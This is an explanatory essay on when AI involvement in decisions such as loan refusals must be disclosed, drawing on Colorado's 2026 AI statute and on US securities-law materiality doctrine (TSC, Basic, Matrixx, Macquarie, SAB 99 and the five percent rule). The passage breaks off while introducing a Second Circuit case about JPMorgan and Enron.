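# Deciding when AI involvement in a decision must be disclosed

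## What a disclosure threshold has to decide

AI disclosure means telling people when and how AI contributed to a product, a service or a decision. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, defines it in roughly those terms. Several laws now require it from organisations that decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. AI contributes to a large share of those decisions, often only by fixing a typo, so each law needs a threshold to separate the contributions an organisation must disclose from those it need not. Lawyers have long used the term materiality for this kind of test, which determines whether a fact is important enough that someone must disclose it or state it correctly.

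Suppose a bank refuses a woman's loan application. AI could have corrected the spelling in her file, summarised the file for the loan officer, scored her credit risk, recommended refusal to an officer who then made the decision, or refused her with no human involved. The refusal letter may read the same in all five cases. A disclosure threshold determines in which of them the bank must tell her that AI was involved.

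Banks already let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). The best recent figures for finance as a whole come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 105 firms that answered its detailed questions, 80% used AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks in several steps) to support decisions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported. Even counting plans for the coming year, at most 9% expected to let agents do things like approve customer outcomes. That figure probably understates how often software decides alone, because an ordinary scoring model with an automatic cut-off can also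 refuse an applicant but wouldn't be called an agent. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sorts the five roles into those it covers and those it excludes. The governor signed it in May 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law excludes spell-checking, along with other listed technologies such as spam filters and spreadsheets, and tools used solely to summarise information for human review. It covers scoring, recommending and outright refusal by machine if the output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor.

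A disclosure threshold that ranks the roles AI can play works only if the ranking matches how much each role matters to the decision, and it isn't hard to construct a loan example where it doesn't.

### Influence and importance

Anyone who draws the line by role is guessing at both influence and importance. Influence is how much the AI output changed the decision, and importance is how much knowing about the AI's role would matter to the person receiving the disclosure.

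Start with the humblest role. The program that corrects spelling also notices that the applicant typed her income as $84,000 when her payslips add up to $48,000. It swaps the digits back. The bank's published minimum for this loan is $50,000, so the bank refuses; without the correction it would have lent her the money. The AI's influence could hardly be larger. Yet she is unlikely to care whether a program or a clerk spotted the slip. She may be annoyed about the minimum, but that is a complaint about the bank's lending policy. (If the correction was wrong she would care a great deal, because then she would have something to contest.)

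In the reverse case, the bank records her telephone interview, and an AI program rates how honest she sounds. The officer glances at the rating, gives it almost no weight, and refuses her because of her existing debts. Even if the rating changed only one decision in a thousand over a year, many applicants would still want to know about it, some of them badly enough to go to another bank. The recording itself may be part of what bothers them, and privacy law can deal with that. But they would care much more about a recording that a program has searched for signs of lying than about one that nobody analyses.

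Summaries raise a different problem, because their influence depends on how the officer uses them. Suppose an applicant's file contains a letter explaining that she missed two payments while in hospital. The AI summary omits the letter, the officer reads only the summary, and the bank refuses her application. The AI produced no score or recommendation, but its omission decided the outcome. On a plain reading of the Colorado exclusion, the bank would not have to disclose anything to her. An officer who reads the whole file, however, could use the same tool every day without it affecting any applicant.

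One can try to measure influence, for instance by counting the decisions that would have come out differently without the AI output, but learning about importance requires asking people. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 participants short hypothetical scenarios in which a writer had used AI, and asked whether the writer needed to disclose it. Participants thought disclosure more necessary when the writer could not have done without the AI's contribution, and when much of the AI's text went straight into the final version. Influence and importance therefore tend to rise together, though they are not the same. Readers also found disclosure more necessary than writers did. When the writer let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary and writers thought it less so.

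The study was about writing, not lending, and its participants were responding to imagined situations. Still, the bank is in the writer's position here, and that split is a problem for any law that lets the bank judge what its customers would want to know.

The legal vocabulary doesn't help, because "material" means different things in different fields. In securities law, a fact is material if it is important enough to matter to an investor. In Colorado, a bank has to disclose AI that it uses to "materially influence" a decision. There, the word refers to how much the AI influences the decision.

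### Who tells whom, and what for

The duty to disclose usually falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or inform its decisions, which in the example is the bank. But the bank may not know much about the system. In the British survey, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, and only 24% reported it for systems they had bought (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Where they lack that knowledge, they rely mostly on vendor assurances and contract terms. Colorado addresses this by also requiring developers to give deployers a description of the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, along with whatever else the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices.

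At least four kinds of people receive disclosures, and they want different things from them. An investor in the bank wants to choose whether to buy, hold or sell. A patient whose doctor has used AI to read a scan wants to choose whether to agree to the treatment. The refused applicant, who has no choice left to make with this bank, wants to contest its decision. To do that, she needs to know what the AI did and what data it used. A regulator wants to hold the bank to account and needs records of thousands of refusals, because a scoring model's unfair treatment of one group of applicants will show up in the overall pattern long before it shows up in any single letter.

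Companies' disclosures to investors show how much the recipient matters. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 recorded AI incidents with the securities disclosures that the companies involved made before and after each one. The disclosures covered two-thirds of the incidents in which a system failed, but only 2% of those in which AI did social harm. Even among the 383 disclosed incidents in the broader category of safety problems, failures and limitations, the relevant passages for 245 named only the company itself as the injured party.

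This does not mean that the companies broke the rules. Securities law requires them to tell investors what matters to investors, and harm to other people counts mainly when it threatens to cost the company money. Some writers therefore propose impact materiality, a standard under which a fact counts if it matters to the people affected, whether or not it matters to investors. Under that standard, the woman's refused loan could count because it may matter a great deal to her, even though it is immaterial to the bank's shareholders.

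The purpose of disclosure also determines its timing. A notice has to come before the decision to help someone choose, and afterwards, with particulars, to help her contest it. Colorado requires both. The bank must give notice before it uses a covered system, though a prominent public posting or a link will do. If it then refuses her, it has thirty days to describe in plain language the role the AI played. It must also explain her rights to correct wrong data and to ask for human review, which she gets "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bank must keep records for three years, and the state attorney general, who enforces the law, can use them to check its compliance. A single threshold determines when all these duties apply, even though an applicant choosing a bank and one contesting a refusal might reasonably want different thresholds.

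### Everything or nothing

If a legislature tried to avoid the problem by requiring banks to disclose every use of AI, most of the disclosures would be trivial. In the British survey, firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as high in materiality (meaning their own estimate of a system's impact, not the securities test), down from 16% two years earlier. The number of high-materiality systems still rose, as Wraight notes, so the total number of systems must have more than doubled, though different firms answered each time. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) similarly found that four of the industry's five most common uses of AI were back-office functions, and process automation was the most common.

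Besides adding clutter, a statement in every refusal letter that the bank used AI would be true in all five versions of the loan, so the applicant could not tell from it whether a machine had refused her or only corrected the letter's punctuation.

The best-known attack on mandatory disclosure is *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011), which argues that such disclosures fail to inform people or improve their decisions, and often hurt the people they are supposed to protect. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) argues that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The book follows an imaginary person who reads every disclosure he encounters. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of the book, describes him pausing a television commercial to read the fine print, then spending breakfast reading just as closely.

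It's a good joke, but it may prove less than they think. *Defending Disclosure*, a review in The Regulatory Review, replied that the two overreach and that mandatory disclosure very often does seem to work. Their criticism of disclosure is also stronger for some purposes than for others, and strongest where people have to study a document before making a choice they would rather make quickly. A woman who has just been denied a loan, and who can ask for a human to look at her case again, has a reason to read two sentences about what the AI did. But the notice has to be that short and about her case, and a duty to disclose everything makes both harder to achieve.

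Requiring nothing fails because deployers mostly won't volunteer that they use AI. The consultancy Capgemini surveyed more than 1,500 executives, and Computing's *AI adoption accelerates despite fears of an AI winter, says research* reports that they remain shy about saying publicly that they use AI in decisions. Fang and colleagues note that some writers also hide their AI use for fear that readers will think less of the work. That fear has some basis. In one experiment described in *How to Disclose?*, employees who learned that AI had written their performance feedback trusted it less, and went on to learn less and do worse at their jobs. Few companies will disclose AI use voluntarily if doing so hurts them and staying silent doesn't. The applicant can't tell from her letter, however carefully she reads it, whether AI was involved, and a right to contest an automated refusal is of little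 use to her if she doesn't know she received one.

### Rules and standards

So the line has to go somewhere in between, and lawmakers can draw it with a rule or a standard. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (2012) defines the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers supply the detail of a rule when they issue the law, while a court or agency supplies the detail of a standard later, when it judges what somebody has already done. For the loan, a rule might be "tell the applicant if the AI score counts for more than a tenth of the total". A standard might be "tell the applicant if AI materially influenced the refusal", which leaves all the facts of the case open to argument.

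Rules catch some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should catch. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) discusses these problems as over- and underinclusiveness. The tenth-of-the-total rule would miss the voice analysis, the summary and the swapped digits, and it would give the bank a reason to set the weight at 9%. Standards create more work and doubt. Whoever writes a rule has to work out where the line belongs once, in advance, while under a standard every bank has to work it out for itself. Each bank also knows the most about its own system and has the most to gain from a convenient answer.

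Whether a rule or a standard is better depends a good deal on how often the question comes up. Banks refuse many loans in much the same way, which favours a rule because the effort of drafting it is spread over all of them. But a rule written for systems that recommend may fit badly once the systems act, whereas a standard can still apply without a new statute. Lawmakers can also use both. Colorado's list of excluded technologies is a detailed rule, while "materially influence" is a standard, even though it is defined.

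Securities law is the natural precedent for AI disclosure thresholds, because American courts, regulators and accountants have spent fifty years deciding which facts about a company matter enough to tell investors. They have used both a rule of thumb (an error below 5% of income is probably immaterial) and a standard that weighs each fact against the total mix of information investors already have. Several AI laws also use terms from securities law, so the people who apply them will likely face the same arguments.

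## The reasonable investor test in US securities law

US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts. Courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would have thought it important. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, writes the detailed disclosure rules. The Supreme Court developed the test for materiality in cases about a takeover, a secret merger negotiation and a cold remedy. In a fourth case, about fuel oil, the Court held that a company can sometimes stay silent about a material fact without breaking the SEC's main antifraud rule.

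### "Might" and "would"

The test first appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In February 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from its founder and his family, and five of National's people joined TSC's ten-member board. That autumn the board proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National stock and warrants (rights to buy more stock later at a fixed price). The two companies asked shareholders for their votes in a joint proxy statement, and the shareholders approved the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, claiming that the statement had left out facts about how much control National already had over TSC and how good the price was.

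The appeals court sided with Northway on these omissions, defining material facts to include "all facts which a reasonable shareholder might consider important". Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Supreme Court, thought "might" was too low a standard and replaced it with "would". An omission is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have thought the missing fact important when voting.

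Marshall's reason was a legal version of the information overload argument. A shareholder might consider almost anything important. If a company could owe heavy damages for leaving any of it out, its managers would protect themselves by disclosing all of it, and "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The argument depends as much on managers' incentives as on shareholders' patience. Marshall cited no evidence that managers behave this way, though it is plausible for managers who take legal advice.

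Marshall required Northway to show only that the missing facts would have had "actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's thinking, not that they would have changed anyone's vote. In the terms of the loan example, this is a test of importance, and a fact can pass it without influencing the outcome. Because managers control what goes into the statement, Marshall also wanted courts to side with shareholders when there was doubt about how critical a fact was.

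The Court also restated the test in a form that lawyers now quote just as often. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to see it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". Materiality therefore depends on what else was disclosed, as TSC's proxy statement shows. The statement disclosed National's 34% stake, the five directors and the jobs they held at National. It omitted that National's president chaired TSC's board and that another National executive chaired the board's executive committee. The Court reasoned that those titles might not add much for a shareholder who already knew about the stake and the directors. If the statement had also omitted the stake and the directors, the omission would clearly have been material.

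The dispute over price was harder. The statement referred to a "substantial premium", and at the market prices printed in it, holders of common stock would receive securities worth 22% more than the shares they gave up. That calculation valued each warrant at $5.25, but the investment bank that had called the deal fair had valued them at about $3.50, because the deal would add some 2.6 million warrants to the 487,000 already in circulation. The appeals court calculated that the premium fell to 2% at $3.50 per warrant. National and TSC replied that TSC's share price had risen in anticipation of the deal, and that the premium was 14% even at the lower warrant price if measured from early October, when they set the terms.

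The Court declined to decide whether the gap between 22% and 14% was material. It left the question for trial, because a judge should decide materiality without a trial only when an omission is so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree.

### A merger that may never happen

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a merger that might never have happened, rather than a deal already put to shareholders in a proxy statement. Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, and Combustion Engineering had been interested in buying it since the mid-1960s. The two companies began talking in September 1976, and a Combustion planning document from that October listed the goal "Acquire Basic Inc. $30 million." During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978, its board endorsed an offer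 of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, claiming that the denials had kept the price down.

The plaintiffs in Basic v. Levinson relied on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. The Court adopted the TSC test for that rule, replacing the reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote with a reasonable investor deciding whether to trade. It then had to apply the test to an event that might not happen.

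Basic proposed a rule that some appeals courts had used, which treated merger talks as immaterial until the two sides had agreed in principle on the price and structure of the deal. Defenders of the rule argued that news of early talks could make investors falsely optimistic, since most such talks fail. They also argued that secrecy helps companies reach deals and that managers need a clear rule to follow.

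Justice Harry Blackmun rejected all three. He answered the first with a lower court's reply that it "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot understand that mergers are risky even when told. This limits the overload argument from TSC. Courts can use materiality to filter out useless information, but not to protect investors from useful information they might misread. He wrote that secrecy may justify not requiring a company to disclose yet, but it does not affect whether investors would care about the information. He also reasoned that convenience does not justify making one event decisive, because such a rule will always cover too much or too little.

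The appeals court had made the opposite mistake by holding that once a company denies merger talks, the talks become material because the denial is false. Under that approach, even a false statement about something trivial would count as material. The Supreme Court required a statement to be misleading about a fact that matters in its own right.

The Court replaced both rules with a formula from a 1968 appeals court decision, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*. The materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing the probability that it will happen against the magnitude of its effect if it does. Suppose a company's shares trade at $30. A buyer may offer $48, but the talks are at an early stage and the chance of a deal is only 10%. The expected gain is 10% of $18, or $1.80 a share, which is 6% of the price. A supply contract that is 90% certain and would add 20 cents a share has an expected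 value of 18 cents, a tenth as much. An investor about to sell at $30 would have good reason to want to know about the unlikely merger, but could ignore the far more likely contract.

The Court listed evidence of a merger's probability and magnitude. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and direct negotiations bear on probability, while the size of the companies and the likely premium over the market price bear on magnitude. No single item short of closing the deal is necessary or sufficient to make merger talks material. The Court did not tell anyone to multiply probability by magnitude, and it gave no numerical threshold for materiality. For a small company about to be absorbed by a larger one, the magnitude is so great that talks can become material very early.

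### Too few cases to prove anything

Weighing an event's probability and magnitude helps when everyone agrees what the event would be, but in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), nobody knew whether there was a problem. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that accounted for about 70% of its sales, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*. Some users said it had destroyed their sense of smell. Investors who sued alleged that Matrixx knew of these reports while it told the market that revenue would rise and that Zicam was safe. Matrixx had warned investors that it could face lawsuits, but they alleged that it hadn't mentioned the ones users had already filed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011).

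The company argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant, meaning that they did not rule out chance as the explanation. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a fixed requirement of statistical significance would "artificially exclude" information that a reasonable investor would consider significant. *High Court Rejects "Statistical Significance" Materiality Argument* (2011) explains that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, so it is reasonable for investors to do so too.

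This didn't make every complaint material. Regulators received nearly 500,000 reports of adverse drug reactions in 2009, according to the opinion as quoted in the National Law Review, and a report alone doesn't show that the drug caused the reaction. The Court required "something more", which could come from the source, content and context of the reports. Statistical significance is still relevant to materiality, as Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality* notes, but not decisive.

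The Court has twice refused to let one convenient criterion decide whether information is material, first an agreement in principle and then a statistical threshold. In 1999, the SEC's staff took a similar position on the five percent rule in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99.

### Material facts that a company may keep secret

The reasonable investor test does not determine when a company must disclose information. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed that question in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids in large tanks, including No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule that would cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted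 for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil was shrinking, and its share price fell about 41%.

If the investors' account was right, they would almost certainly have wanted to know. An SEC regulation, Item 303, also requires companies to describe known trends reasonably likely to have a material effect on their sales or income. The investors argued that violating Item 303 was enough to make Macquarie liable under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the antifraud rule on false and misleading statements.

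The Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b) bans lies and half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what the speaker leaves out. In a pure omission, the speaker says nothing and the silence has no particular meaning. In Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing about it. She contrasted the rule with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, in which Congress expressly made companies liable for leaving required facts out of the registration statement for a sale of securities. Investors can still sue over an Item 303 violation that makes another statement a half-truth, and the SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself.

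Langevoort (2025), in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, argues that the Court drew this line in the wrong place. Sotomayor's example of a half-truth was a seller who mentions two roads planned near his land but not a third that might cut through it. Langevoort imagines a company that describes two threats to its business but omits the worst, in a section where Item 303 requires all of them. Investors who read that section will assume the list is complete, just as the land buyer does. He concedes that a company which openly refused to answer Item 303 would deceive no one. He also doubts that the SEC can make up for the missing private lawsuits, because two of its three tiers of civil penalties require proof of fraud. The Court did not decide whether Macquarie's filings contained a half-truth, so investors can still make his argument, but he expects defendants to use the decision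 against it.

US law allowed people to withhold some important information long before the SEC existed. Langevoort begins with *Laidlaw v. Organ*, an 1817 case in which a merchant learned that the War of 1812 was over and bought a large amount of tobacco before the seller heard the news. Chief Justice John Marshall found no general duty to tell the seller. Companies today can also sometimes withhold important information. A company that pays bribes to win business may not have to disclose them, however material they are. A company that loses sales from its biggest customers may be able to wait until its next quarterly or annual report is due, which can take up to 90 days.

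A disclosure regime needs a duty, which determines who must speak, on what subject and when, and a threshold, which determines which facts on that subject are important enough to include. A company that paid bribes could agree that they were material and still say nothing if it had no duty to disclose them, while a duty with no threshold would make it report even trivial violations such as parking tickets. Item 303 combines the two by requiring companies to report at set times on known trends that are likely to have a material effect.

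The duties are less settled than the threshold. Later in 2024 the Court heard a case about Facebook, then dismissed it without ruling. One question was whether a company may describe a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. Langevoort wrote in 2025 that courts were increasingly striking down new SEC disclosure requirements, now that they no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

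### Disputes about the reasonable investor

A common complaint about the test is that the reasonable investor is a judicial fiction, so a judge who asks what this investor would think may simply be consulting his own opinions. The investor in Basic also calmly weighs the odds of a merger, which few people who buy shares on a rumour do. Defenders can reply that the test needs an invented investor. If courts asked what each plaintiff personally cared about, every omitted fact would become important as soon as the plaintiff lost money. The U.S. Supreme Court compared its reasonable shareholder to the reasonable man of negligence law, who is also invented and whose standards juries usually apply. The defenders' reply justifies an objective test, but it doesn't show that judges imagine investors accurately.

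Hindsight is a more practical worry. By the time a court considers the merger that had a 10% chance, everyone knows it went through. In the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the argument in Basic, the company's lawyer, Joel Sternman, cites Judge Henry Friendly's earlier warning that judging with hindsight could encourage companies to stay silent. Formally, courts must assess a fact as it stood at the time, but few people can forget an outcome on instruction. Companies are probably better protected by the requirement that investors suing under Rule 10b-5 also show that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless. A manager who honestly judged the talks too tentative to matter has a defence even if the court now disagrees. This protection doesn't extend to all of securities law, because Section 11 also covers careless mistakes.

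Companies also complain that they can't apply the test in advance, and the four cases give them some reason to. All four reached the Court before any trial, and the Court didn't finally rule in any of them that the disputed fact was material. A company that reads them learns what evidence to consider but not how much is enough. The Court reasoned in Basic that a clear rule that drew the line in the wrong place would be worse. A company with no duty to speak can avoid the judgment by saying "no comment". When one of the justices raised this with Sternman, he replied that companies would do investors a disservice by saying "no comment" when they honestly believed that nothing was going on. He had a point, because telling people less is often the easiest way to avoid liability under an uncertain test.

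The deepest disagreement is over whether the reasonable investor cares only about financial return. Suppose a church pension fund would sell its shares in a bank if it learned that the bank analysed loan applicants' voices for signs of lying. If only returns count, the bank need not disclose the practice unless it is likely to cost the bank money through lawsuits or lost customers. The disagreement matters a great deal in practice because companies rarely disclosed the social harms covered in *Whose Risks Count?*.

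Each side can find support in the opinions. In TSC, the U.S. Supreme Court didn't say what a fact must be "important" for, and it was writing about a vote. Shareholders can vote against a merger because it would close the factory in their town. But the Court also noted, without objection, that several appeals courts had counted facts that might affect the value of the securities. In Basic, the Court gave the example of a shareholder who saw through the company's denials and thought the shares were worth more than their price, but sold them anyway because of political pressure to divest from that kind of company. His suit would fail because he could not claim to have relied on the market price. That passage concerns reliance, not materiality, so it doesn't settle the question either.

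Those who favour the narrow reading can argue that a single goal limits what the test covers. If investors may care about anything, the standard soon reverts from "would" to "might". Opponents reply that "substantial likelihood" already screens out eccentric concerns, and that when many large shareholders do ask about something, a court should not call them unreasonable. The narrow reading is easier to apply, mostly because there is better evidence of what moves a share price than of what troubles a shareholder's conscience. The two readings often lead to the same result. Langevoort treats bribery as material because it is risky and may not last as a way of winning business, and an investor who simply disapproves of bribery would want to know about it too.

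### What makes the test workable

Courts have used the test for fifty years despite these disputes, and the SEC now applies it to what companies tell investors about AI. Several features of securities markets make that possible.

One is that the test has a single type of reader. Investors differ in wealth, patience and skill, but nearly all of them want to know what a company is worth, so a court can imagine one of them without leaving out most of the others. (Courts in some states ask a similar question about patients, who have less in common with one another.)

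The reasonable investor also faces a single type of decision. The shareholders in TSC were voting and those in Basic were selling, but both were deciding whether to part with shares on the terms available, so the Court could apply the test from TSC in Basic almost unchanged.

Changes in a share's price after news comes out are evidence of what investors thought of that news. In Basic the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the price of a widely traded share reflects most public information about the company, and it let investors rely on that assumption when they sued as a group. A 41% fall like Macquarie's is a fairly strong sign that the news mattered to investors. But Justice Byron White, who agreed with the Court about materiality, objected that judges had "no staff economists" and no means of testing theories about markets. Langevoort reports that prices also respond to things as small as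 managers' facial expressions and tone of voice when analysts question them. A company can also make price changes harder to interpret by releasing good and bad news together. Share prices are still useful evidence because they come from people risking their own money and courts can look them up.

Finally, the courts build up precedent. The formula in Basic came from a case about a mining company, and the Court later used Basic to decide a case about a cold remedy. Lawyers for the next company can compare their facts with those of earlier cases, which partly makes up for the lack of a clear rule. But Langevoort complains that skilled lawyers also study the pattern of decisions and draft around it, until compliance "becomes wordplay". These rulings exist only because investors who lose money have a reason to sue, and can pool their claims when each one's loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit.

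## The five percent rule and the SEC's objection to it

Accountants have to judge materiality far more often than courts do. Most audits turn up errors, such as an invoice recorded in the wrong month or a pallet of stock counted twice, and the company has to decide which ones to correct. Many accountants use a shortcut called the five percent rule, which says an error is probably immaterial if it comes to less than 5% of a benchmark, usually income. In 1999 the SEC's staff objected to how companies were using the rule, though not to the rule itself.

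### Five percent of what?

According to the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), companies developed thresholds such as the five percent rule over time to help them prepare their accounts, and auditors used them too. No legislature or regulator created the rule. The traditional version had an exception for egregious circumstances, such as theft by senior managers. In 1980 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting standards, considered whether to set official percentages. Regulators had already done so for a few disclosures, at levels from 1% to 10%. One study suggested that many auditors used 5% to 10% of net income, while another found that their judgments varied a lot. The board decided against a formula because it thought that only people with all the facts could judge materiality properly.

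Audit firms kept the 5% figure in their manuals. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) cites earlier research on the eight largest firms, six of which expected, suggested or required auditors to set their overall threshold at 5% of pre-tax income. For a company that earns $40 million before tax, that is $2 million. Under the manuals, auditors could tolerate known errors of only 50% to 90% of the threshold, here $1 million to $1.8 million, to leave room for undetected errors.

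The calculation is simple division, but choosing what to divide by is hard. Suppose a furniture maker overstates its stock of finished chairs, and therefore its pre-tax income, by $3 million.

| Benchmark | Amount | The $3 million error as a share | 5% of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 billion | 0.3% | $50 million |
| Total assets | $800 million | 0.4% | $40 million |
| Pre-tax income for the year | $40 million | 7.5% | $2 million |
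| Pre-tax income for the quarter | $8 million | 37.5% | $0.4 million |

The error easily passes a test based on revenue or assets but fails one based on income. Income is the usual choice because it sums up how the company performed, but it can change sharply from year to year. If the furniture maker's income fell to $2 million next year, the same error would be 150% of it. Revenue and assets are steadier, but 5% of this company's revenue is more than its entire profit, so under a revenue test it could report a healthy profit in a year when it lost money.

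Real companies face the same problem. In Acito and colleagues' sample, 5% of the median company's earnings was $3 million, and 5% of its assets was $84 million. They found that gap hard to justify, because an accounting error usually changes both by a similar dollar amount. Some companies apply a lower percentage, between 0.5% and 3%, to the larger benchmarks. This accounts for the difference in scale, but the company then chooses the percentage as well as the benchmark.

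### Why the SEC's staff objected

A manager who knows the threshold also knows how large an error the auditor is likely to let through. According to Acito and colleagues, the SEC issued the bulletin because it was concerned that managers relied too heavily on rules like 5% of earnings and used them to hide small errors that could still matter to investors. Hiding errors this way is a form of earnings management, which means adjusting the accounts to reach the profit managers want to report. Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, had raised the problem in 1998.

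The SEC's staff began with an example in which a company and its auditor find errors that together overstate net income by 4% and earnings per share by two cents. No item is wrong by more than 5%, so they conclude that the accounts can stand. If two cents is a 4% overstatement, the company earned 50 cents a share and reported 52. Suppose stock analysts had forecast 51 cents. The company would then have told the market that it beat a forecast it missed, and the errors would still be acceptable under the five percent rule.

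The SEC staff said that a company could not assume errors below a percentage threshold were immaterial, and that relying only on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They did not object to using 5% as a first step, which could support a preliminary assumption that a smaller error was unlikely to be material, but they called the percentage "only the beginning of an analysis of materiality".

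The staff based their reasoning on the total mix test from TSC. A reasonable investor would consider the circumstances around an error as well as its size, and a percentage captures only the size. The staff presented this as an explanation of existing law. The bulletin is not an SEC rule and doesn't carry the Commission's official approval, but companies have good reason to follow it because the staff review their filings.

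### What can make a small error material

The staff listed nine circumstances, which accountants call qualitative factors, that may make a numerically small error material. In the most familiar ones, the error masks a change in earnings or another trend, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, or turns a loss into a profit (or the reverse). If the furniture maker lost $200,000 and reported a profit of $100,000, the error would be trivial next to its revenue, but investors would believe the company was making money.

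An error can also matter because it affects whether the company complies with regulations or with loan covenants, the conditions a lender attaches to a loan. Suppose the furniture maker's bank can demand immediate repayment if the company's short-term assets fall below a set multiple of its short-term debts. Overstating its stock of chairs by $3 million could conceal that it has broken this condition. The list also includes errors that conceal an unlawful transaction and errors that increase managers' pay, for instance by triggering a bonus.

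The last two factors are where the error falls and how precisely the item can be measured. An error in a small division matters more if managers have told investors that the company's future depends on that division. A company can check what it owes its suppliers almost to the cent but can only estimate what a lawsuit will cost, so a deviation that is material in the first figure may be trivial in the second.

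"Qualitative" here refers only to circumstances that affect how an investor reads the financial figures. The SEC's staff expressly left aside whether something could be material for non-financial reasons. The list therefore does not cover a church pension fund's moral objections to a company's conduct.

The staff were also wary of using share prices to judge materiality. They quoted FASB's view that the market's likely reaction is "too blunt an instrument to be depended on" by itself. But they said managers should take the likely reaction into account if they expect a known error to move the price significantly, perhaps because similar news has done so before.

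The list isn't exhaustive, and the staff gave the factors no weights, so a company with a 1% error and two factors present has to decide for itself whether the error is material. The bulletin explains how the factors can make a small error material, but it doesn't address whether circumstances can make a large one immaterial, which turned out to be the question companies most needed answered.

### Deliberate errors and errors that cancel out

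Suppose a finance director deliberately adds 3% to profit. The SEC's staff counted such intent as evidence, though not proof, that an error was material, since she presumably believed investors would care about the difference. The staff also thought investors would want to know if managers regularly misstated earnings by just less than the threshold, because every profit figure would then include a margin that managers controlled.

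Deliberate errors can be illegal even when they are immaterial. A separate part of securities law requires companies to keep books accurate in "reasonable detail", meaning enough detail to satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. Small slips in routine systems generally don't violate that requirement, and companies don't have to spend large sums fixing them. The staff cited a former SEC chairman's view that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds". But the staff thought it unlikely that leaving a known error in place could ever be reasonable if it was part of senior managers' efforts to manage earnings. An auditor who finds such a violation must make sure the directors who oversee the audit learn of it, even if the amount is immaterial.

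The staff also limited how companies may combine errors. A company must first consider each error separately, and it can't excuse a material error because another cancels it. If it overstates both revenue and expenses by $200 million, its profit is correct, but the business looks bigger than it is. The company must then add the errors up, because several that are immaterial alone may be material together. The staff urged particular care when offsetting an error in an estimate against an error in something the company could measure exactly.

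Errors can also build up over time. Suppose the furniture maker overstates its stock by another $1 million every year for five years. Each year's addition is only 2.5% of its $40 million income, but by the fifth year the balance sheet is wrong by $5 million, or 12.5% of income. A company that looked only at each year's addition would never have to correct anything. In 2006 the SEC's staff issued another bulletin that requires companies to measure errors both by the year's addition and by the accumulated total.

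### Two banks of numbers in court

Courts don't have to follow staff bulletins, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, treats this one as persuasive. In two well-known cases, it started from the 5% threshold and reached opposite results.

The Second Circuit's *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase* (2009) arose from the collapse of the energy company Enron. JPMorgan Chase shareholders alleged that the bank had helped Enron disguise loans as gas sales. The bank passed money through Mahonia, an entity it had created, and Mahonia paid Enron in advance for gas that nobody intended to deliver. JPMorgan listed these deals as trading assets in its accounts, but the shareholders thought they should have been listed as loans.

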